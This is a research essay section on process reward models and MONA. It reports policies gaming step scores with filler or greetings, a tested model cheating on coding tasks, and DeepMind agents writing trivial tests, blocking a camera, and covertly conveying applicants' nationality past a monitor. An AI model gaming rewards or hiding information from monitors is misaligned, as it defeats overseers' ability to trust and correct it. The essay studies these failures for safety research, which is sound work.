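ProcessBench tests PRMs on finished solutions, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing what it writes to raise its score. The claim that rewarding steps removes the incentive to game outcomes has to hold during this training. In most published experiments where a PRM was the main reward, the policy learned to game the step scores instead, sometimes within 50 updates.

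### Why a step scorer can be gamed

A PRM is trained on a fixed set of solutions, nearly all written by models attempting to solve the problem. It will overrate some text, especially text unlike anything in that set. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are sound or merely overrated. If the PRM stays fixed, the policy learns to produce the kinds of responses it overrates. OpenAI's team had also searched for overrated solutions, but sent them to labellers so that the next PRM would score them correctly.

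*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to rely naively on PRM scores as the main reward, and DeepSeek gave up on PRMs partly for the same reason.

Even choosing among candidates can expose a PRM's mistakes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a PRM pick the best of N candidate steps at each point in a solution. Accuracy fell from 70.0% with two candidates to 57.7% with 24. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had 90 problems and that about 11 fewer were solved with 24 candidates. But with a PRM trained on automatic labels, accuracy generally rose with N.

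### Sums, products and minimums

What the policy learns also depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each step of a four-step solution. The policy could add eight filler steps that also score 0.9, or it could instead write a single empty remark that scores 0.99.

| Response | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with 4 steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
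| The same solution with 8 filler steps | 10.8 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| One empty remark at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding the scores rewards padding, since the longer response gets three times the reward for the same mathematics. Multiplying them penalizes padding, but it penalizes necessary steps just as much. With the minimum, length has no effect unless an added step scores below the worst existing one. Under both the product and the minimum, though, the response that doesn't attempt the problem gets the highest reward in the table.

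*Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewards each step with the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, so the total reward is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. A step at 0.9 gets about −0.105, so four such steps total −0.42 and twelve total −1.26. No step's reward can be above zero, so a policy can keep its total higher by writing fewer steps.

### Policies that padded their solutions

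In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, rewarding right answers and adding the PRM's score for every step. The PRM was trained on automatic labels like those used in Math-Shepherd.

The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training. Training on right answers alone raised this to 30.6%, and adding an ORM's score did not change it. Adding the PRM's scores instead lowered accuracy below its starting level, to 11.2%, after one pass through the data.

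The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one response about a number sequence, the first steps were vague statements, such as saying it would try to understand the pattern, and the PRM scored them as high as 0.98. Later steps were only single words and an emoji. The response received a total reward of 146.42, and a correct answer could have contributed at most 5 of that.

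The PRM gave some of the late filler steps scores of only 0.12 to 0.20, which means it rated them as probably wrong. They still increased the total reward, because any positive score raises a sum. So the padding came partly from the PRM overrating vague steps and partly from summing the scores, which rewarded even steps with low ratings.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.95 earns 0 and one scored 0.4 earns −0.5, so filler can at best earn nothing. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, ignoring the final step. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are

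0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15, and 0.95.

These add up to 0.9, the first step's score. From the second step on, they add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Later steps therefore can't increase the credit that an earlier step receives.

Using both repairs together raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. The repairs stopped the collapse by capping the reward for steps, which left the reward for a correct answer as the largest part of the total. On a task where a policy could reach the outcome by cheating, it would still get most of the reward for doing so.

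More familiar remedies worked less well. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated text, the padded versions could still score higher under either a length penalty or a length adjustment. Normalising the PRM's scores gave 29.7% after two passes through the data but 12.4% after five, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure.

### Policies that stopped solving the problem

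The PRM that Gao and colleagues used was trained without human judgements of steps, so a defender of process supervision could blame the labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best open PRM in the original benchmark. When they used the sum of its scores as the reward, training still collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% at the start.

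The policy in this case learned to think about problems without solving them. In a training example from the paper, the PRM approved three opening steps of general thinking and correctly gave negative scores to errors in the solution that followed. The PRM had judged the steps reasonably, but summing its scores produced a bad training signal that made the general thinking more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely.

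Cheng and colleagues therefore used the minimum. Their method credits each step, up to and including the worst one, with the worst score in the response, and gives later steps nothing. To approximate this, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to

exp(−r / T),

with T set to 0.1. In an invented response whose steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the middle step gets 99.8% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to about 0.20.

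The method delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the number of right answers fell sharply, and similar failures occurred in every run that used the PRM alone. The policy had begun to answer with thanks, birthday greetings or nothing (the empty response in the table above). The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark gets a high score even if no solution follows.

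Before that point the PRM had been useful. The policy trained on it averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on right answers, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many training steps. But these scores come from the best checkpoint the team saved, so they don't reflect what happened later.

The most stable version used the PRM for all 8,000 training problems and supplied known answers for about 800 of them. It averaged 53.3% across five tests, five points above answer-only training, but without one of those tests the lead is about 0.6 points. The mixture also came first for the other two base models. Outcome supervision was therefore the remedy for gaming the steps, which is awkward for the incentive claim.

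Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar failures with two other PRMs when correct final answers earned no separate reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME. The first PRM estimated the chance of success, and its score for the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The second PRM, from the Qwen team, was built to detect wrong steps, and its lowest step score served as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy's every answer had become one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

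Tiwari and colleagues tested what the first PRM had been rewarding by rephrasing the trained policy's responses without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 exam, training had raised the PRM's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They attribute that drop, 43% of the gain, to style. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it isn't good evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had barely improved.

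This is a harsh test because AIME problems are far too hard for a model of that size, and rewarding right answers might also have taught it little. The experiment shows that a model can get high step scores and still fail completely, but not how often this would happen to a policy that could solve the problems.

### Human labels were easier to game

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides a better-controlled comparison. It trains two PRMs on the same solutions, one with PRM800K's human labels and the other with only a language model's probabilities that each step is correct. It then trains policies against each PRM, using the minimum step score and several random seeds, and changes only the source of the reward.

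With a PRM trained on human labels, a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model's training collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, and a smaller version lasted several hundred. With the unsupervised PRM, both models finished training with no sign of gaming. The larger one solved 82.9% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 80.1% when it was trained on right answers instead. A general-purpose model eventually gamed both PRMs.

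This is encouraging for step rewards, since a PRM supported a full training run without an answer key. It is less encouraging for the safety argument, which relied on people endorsing the steps, because the PRM that had learned from human endorsement failed first. The paper doesn't establish exactly what caused the difference. It also reports that its unsupervised PRM may lag behind the best supervised ones at locating errors, so a good score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee that a PRM will hold up as a reward during training.

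### Making the steps count only when the outcome is right

Another fix gives the process reward only if the outcome passes a check. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the code-generation method Posterior-GRPO makes its process reward depend on the result of running the program. *VeriGate* also proposes a gate on the process reward, controlled by a verifier.

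A gate would stop a policy from earning any reward for greetings or filler that never reach an answer. It should also increase the reward for good reasoning among responses that pass. But it depends on the check being reliable. The hypothetical agent that edits its file of expected results would pass the tests, and then get extra reward for clear, correct steps. To prevent this, the step scorer would have to give the edit a low score.

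### Gaming when only the outcome counts

Good evidence also supports the worry that led to process supervision. A verifiable reward can be wrong when the program that computes it is flawed. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a study of test suites that accept programs able to pass only the visible tests. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed. That run also used a PRM with doubled rewards, so it doesn't show what the answer reward would have done alone.

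Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to gaming. Li and colleagues describe one group of recent studies in which training mostly passes on whatever gaming the base model already did, and random errors in up to 20% of the checker's verdicts make almost no difference. In a second group, training amplifies gaming that was barely present at first.

Li and colleagues tried to reconcile them with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 13% before training to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, but the runs varied enough that it may not have risen. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all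 ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

The problems share one network, so training on each affects the others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 pushes the model away from that answer, but if it accepts the answer on all of them, all the training pushes the model towards it. The number of errors in a checker may therefore matter less than whether the same trick works on every problem. A network this small is weak evidence about language models, but the mechanism would explain why policies gamed PRMs with stock phrases and greetings, which can score well on any problem, rather than with a particular false step, which helps with only one. Editing the file of expected results would also work on every task where the agent can reach that file.

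There is also evidence of gaming in leading models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working hours, that it can complete in 50% of attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks and that METR normally counts rule-breaking as failure.

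| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The estimate varies by a factor of about 24 depending on how one treats the cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several long tasks, and according to R&D World the resulting confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

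These results show that a capable model will break the rules of a task often enough to make its score hard to interpret, but they don't show why. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Sol's training to establish which rewards it used, and METR measured only the finished model. Outcome rewards are a plausible cause, because rewarding a model for passing tests also rewards cheating that the tests miss, but there could be others.

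### What a fair comparison would need

Evidence that models game outcome rewards supports the concern behind process supervision, but it doesn't show whether a PRM would have prevented the gaming. Most experiments with PRMs used math problems with a hidden answer key, so the policy had no way to tamper with the outcome. These experiments revealed a new weakness that PRMs introduce, but they did not test whether PRMs prevent gaming of the outcome reward.

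Gaming a PRM can also be easier to notice than gaming an outcome reward. A model that writes birthday greetings instead of proofs is useless, and anyone with an answer key will notice, whereas a model that rewrites its tests appears to have succeeded. On this evidence, gaming a PRM may be less dangerous, although the difference could come from the tasks. In policy advice, where no answer key exists, gamed steps might look like excellent work.

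A defender can fairly object that the PRMs in these experiments were small and fixed. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the PRM as the policy changes and using PRMs that write out their judgements. DeepSeek's proof verifier, which the team kept retraining, shows that a learned judge of reasoning can remain useful in training, but not how well it would work on a policy that could cheat.

A developer could compare the rewards fairly by training copies of one capable policy on the same programming tasks, with the expected results in a file that the policy can edit. One copy would learn from passing the tests, another from step scores, and a third from both. The developer would run each version several times with the same number of updates, and report the labels and computing power each reward required. The people or models grading the steps would need instructions about which actions are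 permitted as well as which are correct, and should not be shown whether the tests eventually passed.

Neither reward could be used to measure success. The developer would need a second set of tests that the agent cannot reach and a record of every edit to the file. Training would have to continue well past the first good results, and the report would have to include the final checkpoint, because some of the failures above appeared late. Reviewers would also need to look for cheating spread over several steps that are each acceptable on their own, and to check that the agent had not just stopped writing down its plans.

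The comparison should also be between policies with equal levels of honest success. A policy that answers every task with a greeting never edits the test file, so it would rank best if policies were judged only by how often they cheat.

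## Tests of process supervision designed for safety

In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models in two ways on small tasks where cheating earned more reward than honest work. Both methods gave the same reward for each step. The models learned to cheat over two steps when later rewards also counted towards earlier actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They didn't learn to cheat this way when each action earned only its own reward, even though the graders couldn't recognise the cheating.

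MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training ignores whatever happens after an action. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer looks ahead and scores the action by how useful it seems likely to be, before seeing the results. MONA is a form of process supervision, but its purpose is to remove the incentive to cheat.

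### From tampering to approval in advance

The argument for MONA goes back to the 2022 DeepMind study of grade-school maths. Besides the assistant that nudges its users, Uesato and colleagues considered agents that gain power and take control of their own feedback. An agent is rewarded for such *tampering* only if the corrupted feedback counts towards the earlier action that corrupted it, and rating each action separately prevents that.

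The alternative to process supervision is to keep rewarding outcomes and penalise tampering whenever someone finds it. Uesato and colleagues objected that this works only for tampering people can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has changed its users' preferences, and many innocent-looking decisions can add up to a large effect. Their experiments couldn't test the argument, because the only actions in GSM8K are reasoning steps, which can't change how anyone grades the next step.

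Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up process-based supervision that August. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, drew heavily on conversations with the researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay mentioned earlier that predicts a very large alignment tax, at first misunderstood the proposal. After a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky, he described it like this:

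1. The AI thinks in a closed environment, without internet access or contact with people, and then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email.
2. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors stop the AI and judge how reasonable the action looks, without carrying it out.
3. Training uses that judgement to adjust only the thinking the AI has done since its previous action.

Ought wanted people to understand the components of a system. Karnofsky's version allows the AI to think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, as long as it can't affect the outside world during that time. This version is meant to prevent a kind of escalation in which an AI might do something slightly improper that nobody notices, get better results, and be more likely to do it again after training. Over time it could become bolder and better at hiding what it does. If the results of its actions never affect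 training, this process can't start.

Byrnes agrees that the proposal solves this problem. But an AI could also behave well throughout training and later turn against its supervisors because it has acquired a goal they didn't intend. Training it to think well in private would teach it to plan, and it could use that skill to pursue such a goal. Byrnes thinks this danger is still massive. Karnofsky thinks it is noticeably less likely than the danger of training an AI to pursue unintended outcomes.

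### Which rewards count towards an action

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA credits the same action with

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval.

In an invented two-step task, the honest path earns the agent 0.2 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. The agent could instead set up an exploit in the first step, which earns 0, and use it in the second, which earns 1. These figures include any approval. If the discount factor γ is 1, ordinary training favours the exploit, because it earns 1 in total and the honest path earns 0.7. A lower γ helps only if it is very low, because the exploit's return (γ) exceeds the honest path's (0.2 + 0.5γ) whenever γ is above 0.4. MONA compares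 only 0.2 with 0 at the first step, so it favours the honest path.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer's score for the first step. If the overseer thought the set-up looked good and gave it 0.3, MONA would favour it too. MONA also doesn't discourage the exploit itself, so an agent that found the set-up already in place would still earn 1 for using it.

The numbers in this example could also be scores from a PRM. If training adds up the step scores, as in several of the experiments where policies learned to pad their solutions, the second step's score counts towards the first, and training favours the set-up. Scoring every step does not by itself remove the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of process supervision under ordinary reinforcement learning. They say it favours a process that looks good and *also* earns a high outcome reward.

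Uesato and colleagues had avoided this problem with PRM-RL, a method that treated each step as a separate episode. The policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the one the PRM scored highest was kept as the starting point for the next round, for up to 15 steps. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen steps, so no step gained credit from a later one. With one attempt per problem, this policy's error rate was 34.4%, compared with 31.2% for a policy trained on an outcome reward model's scores for whole solutions. Choosing one step at a time may explain part of the higher error rate, though the reward models also differed.

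### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's advantage as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive exists wherever a path runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts towards that action.

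Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state of the world, so the agent has an incentive to control those states. Under MONA, the paths stop at the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later exploit, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

The theorem describes what training rewards, which doesn't fully determine what a model does. A model might acquire goals in some other way and take a step that commits it to a harmful plan. Training would not have encouraged that step, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it either.

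### Writing the tests that grade the program

The first experiment resembles the earlier example of an agent that can edit its tests. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed.

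Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems. They told the model to program badly because it was already so good at these problems that reinforcement learning would otherwise have had little to improve.

Under ordinary training, the reward for writing tests also included the program's score. The agents learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and then wrote programs that did little more than pass them. They earned high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests that they never saw. The MONA agents had lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

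The grader did not penalise trivial tests for either kind of agent. The MONA agents had no incentive to write them, because easier tests didn't raise the score for the step in which they were written. Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, so the MONA agents' avoidance of it can't be explained by a failure to discover it.

MONA's alignment tax here was positive when measured by the reward the developer could see, but negative when measured by the separate tests. A developer without those tests would probably have chosen the agents that cheated, so even a negative tax might not lead to adoption.

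MONA also could not prevent a simpler exploit on its own. An agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result without solving the problem. MONA doesn't discourage this because it takes only one step. The DeepMind team saw some agents do it, but in the final version a penalty for long programs outweighed the reward for doing so.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

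In the second experiment, the same kind of model reviewed made-up loan applications. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Another model read the summary and penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision that matched the data earned 1 and any other decision earned −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

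0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinarily trained agents exceeded this, although the monitor almost never detected a mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agents' reward fell sharply. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for one group than for the other. The MONA agents reached a reward of roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions. The researchers ran each method five times.

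The team also tested whether the cheating took two steps. They gave the ordinarily trained agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agents, so the agents were exploiting the way any such model would read the summaries. Later the agents did much better than the copy, which suggests they had learned to write a code and to read it.

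In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned more. The ordinarily trained agent still hid it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. This matters for the proposal to leave reasoning unrewarded, because a model can conceal its reasons even if nobody penalises it for stating them. The result also suggests that the monitor, which provided the approval in this experiment, contributed little to MONA's success.

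### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a much simpler agent but let it act for up to 50 steps. On a grid of 16 squares, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step it took. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both boxes and earn about twice as much.

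Farquhar and colleagues varied the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximises its reward. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. The team based the approval on a calculation of how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. The experiment therefore assumed a good overseer and did not test how to get one.

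They then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, though even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without cheating. It also needed a longer horizon when there was no approval at all. So training with a short horizon prevented the cheating, and approval let the agent do the task despite that short horizon.

Some runs started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA trained it to stop, which is good evidence that the method changes which behavior training rewards as well as which actions the agent happens to try.

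A fourth experiment, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so the experiment did not test whether MONA can prevent lasting collusion.

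### Approval that looks at results

A developer might try to improve the approval by checking what happens after an action, and Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They had an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Each step still earned only its own score, but the agent cheated again by learning to choose a tone that led the copy to the rewarded decision.

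Math-Shepherd labels reasoning steps in much the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues list it among the automatic methods that MONA's approval can't use. A PRM therefore has to meet two conditions to provide this kind of protection, and many training methods meet only one or neither:

| Training method | Do later rewards count towards a step? | Does the step's own score depend on outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
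| Adding up scores from a PRM trained on human labels | Yes | Not directly |
| Adding up scores from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | Yes | Yes |
| Progress rewards combined with an outcome reward, as Setlur and colleagues used them | Yes, the outcome reward does | Yes |
| PRM-RL | No | Indirectly |
| MONA | No | No |

The entry for PRM-RL is "indirectly" because Uesato and colleagues built the PRM by further training an outcome reward model on human step labels. They also used final answers to choose which version of the policy to keep.

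Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that an overseer may still do a great deal of work before approving an action, such as hearing the agent's explanation, organising a forecasting exercise or spending thousands of hours on research. The paper is more cautious about relying on forecasters. In the loan task, people betting on the agent's reward might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning the reason. The overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it.

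In the safest and most restrictive form of approval the paper describes, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does next. This allows plans that the overseer can understand but could not have produced.

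### An extension with a learned overseer

Farquhar and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and released the code for the camera task. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, used that code in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* to study what happens when the overseer is a trained model.

According to the data released with the original paper, ordinarily trained agents ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from the released files without repeating the full neural-network training, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which uses no neural network.

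For the learned overseer, Heath trained one small model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The overseer's approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or started to cheat. Heath's experiment therefore doesn't show how well MONA works with a learned overseer.

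### What approval in advance could cost

OpenAI had hoped that process supervision would spread because it performed better. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA, by contrast, will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They think a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts.

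The paper proves that MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards, a MONA agent chooses the best action assuming the expert will take over, so it does at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects the best possible play, the agent plays as well as possible.

But this proof uses the measured reward. In the camera task, blocking the camera earns the most measured reward, so an overseer who predicted that reward correctly would approve of blocking it. The overseer instead has to predict whether people will get what they want, which is harder to define and check.

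Byrnes expects the drawback to be much greater. To explain how strange the training is, he imagines an employee who believes the world will end when they send their next email. Their boss will then judge them only on whether sending it seemed like a good idea. This employee wouldn't care whether the project succeeded, or even whether anyone read the email.

Byrnes thinks an AI trained like this would struggle to use what it had learned during a project. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it treats the steel in its bolts. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell it apart from thousands of similar questions that would achieve nothing. To judge it, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

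He thinks gathering information would be especially difficult. An AI might ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can check whether the request sounds reasonable, but not whether the AI is really unsure. Training would therefore favour questions that auditors expect to be useful, which may not be the ones the AI needs to ask.

These objections are strongest for a very capable AI with an overseer who knows much less about the project. Byrnes allows that the tax could be zero or even negative for current systems. An overseer with AI assistance or a full record of the project might also do better, but this would take time, and the experiments so far don't show how much.

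### Gaming a single step

An agent can try to make its present action look better than it is, even when it has no later exploit to prepare. A commenter on the blog post asked whether a computer-using agent would learn actions that pleased the judges but achieved nothing. The worry is reasonable, because policies in some PRM experiments learned to pad their solutions or avoid the problem.

A commenter who appears to be Rohin Shah, one of the post's authors, replied that mistakes in approval would often be harmless for an agent of modest ability. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back at the next step and then clicking on the booking page. The agent would be slow but not useless. The commenter also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many simple errors.

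Farquhar and colleagues argue that gaming one step is usually less dangerous than gaming a long task. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation, and developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Whether this holds depends on the task. Deleting the only copy of a database takes one command, so a brief step can still be too large to be safe.

Developers can also let rewards count over a few steps and use approval for everything beyond them. The camera experiments suggest that this improves performance, but the safe number of steps depends on how many steps the exploit takes. When blocking the camera required more boxes, rewards could count over more steps without the agent cheating. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit would take.

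### Where the method might be worth its cost

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current AI systems. They would first improve monitoring and correct the reward when they find cheating, because people can still detect most problems before they cause great harm. They see a stronger case for MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust a monitor to catch them all.

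Giving up outcome rewards has little benefit for a short maths problem with a known answer, but more for a month-long research project, where the developer may have to rely on the agent's own report of what it achieved. If the whole project earns one reward, the agent can benefit from an early decision that makes its later results hard to check. One commenter on the blog post argued that an agent can game a person's approval more easily when the person judges the result of several weeks' work rather than a single step. That is plausible, but Byrnes's objection is also strongest for long projects, because the overseer has more context to miss.

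The experiments don't settle which effect would be larger. The successful tests with language models had two steps each, and the longer test used a grid of 16 squares. The experiments show that changing which rewards count towards an action can prevent some cheating that the overseer doesn't recognise. None required an overseer to judge one step of a project that had already been running for weeks.
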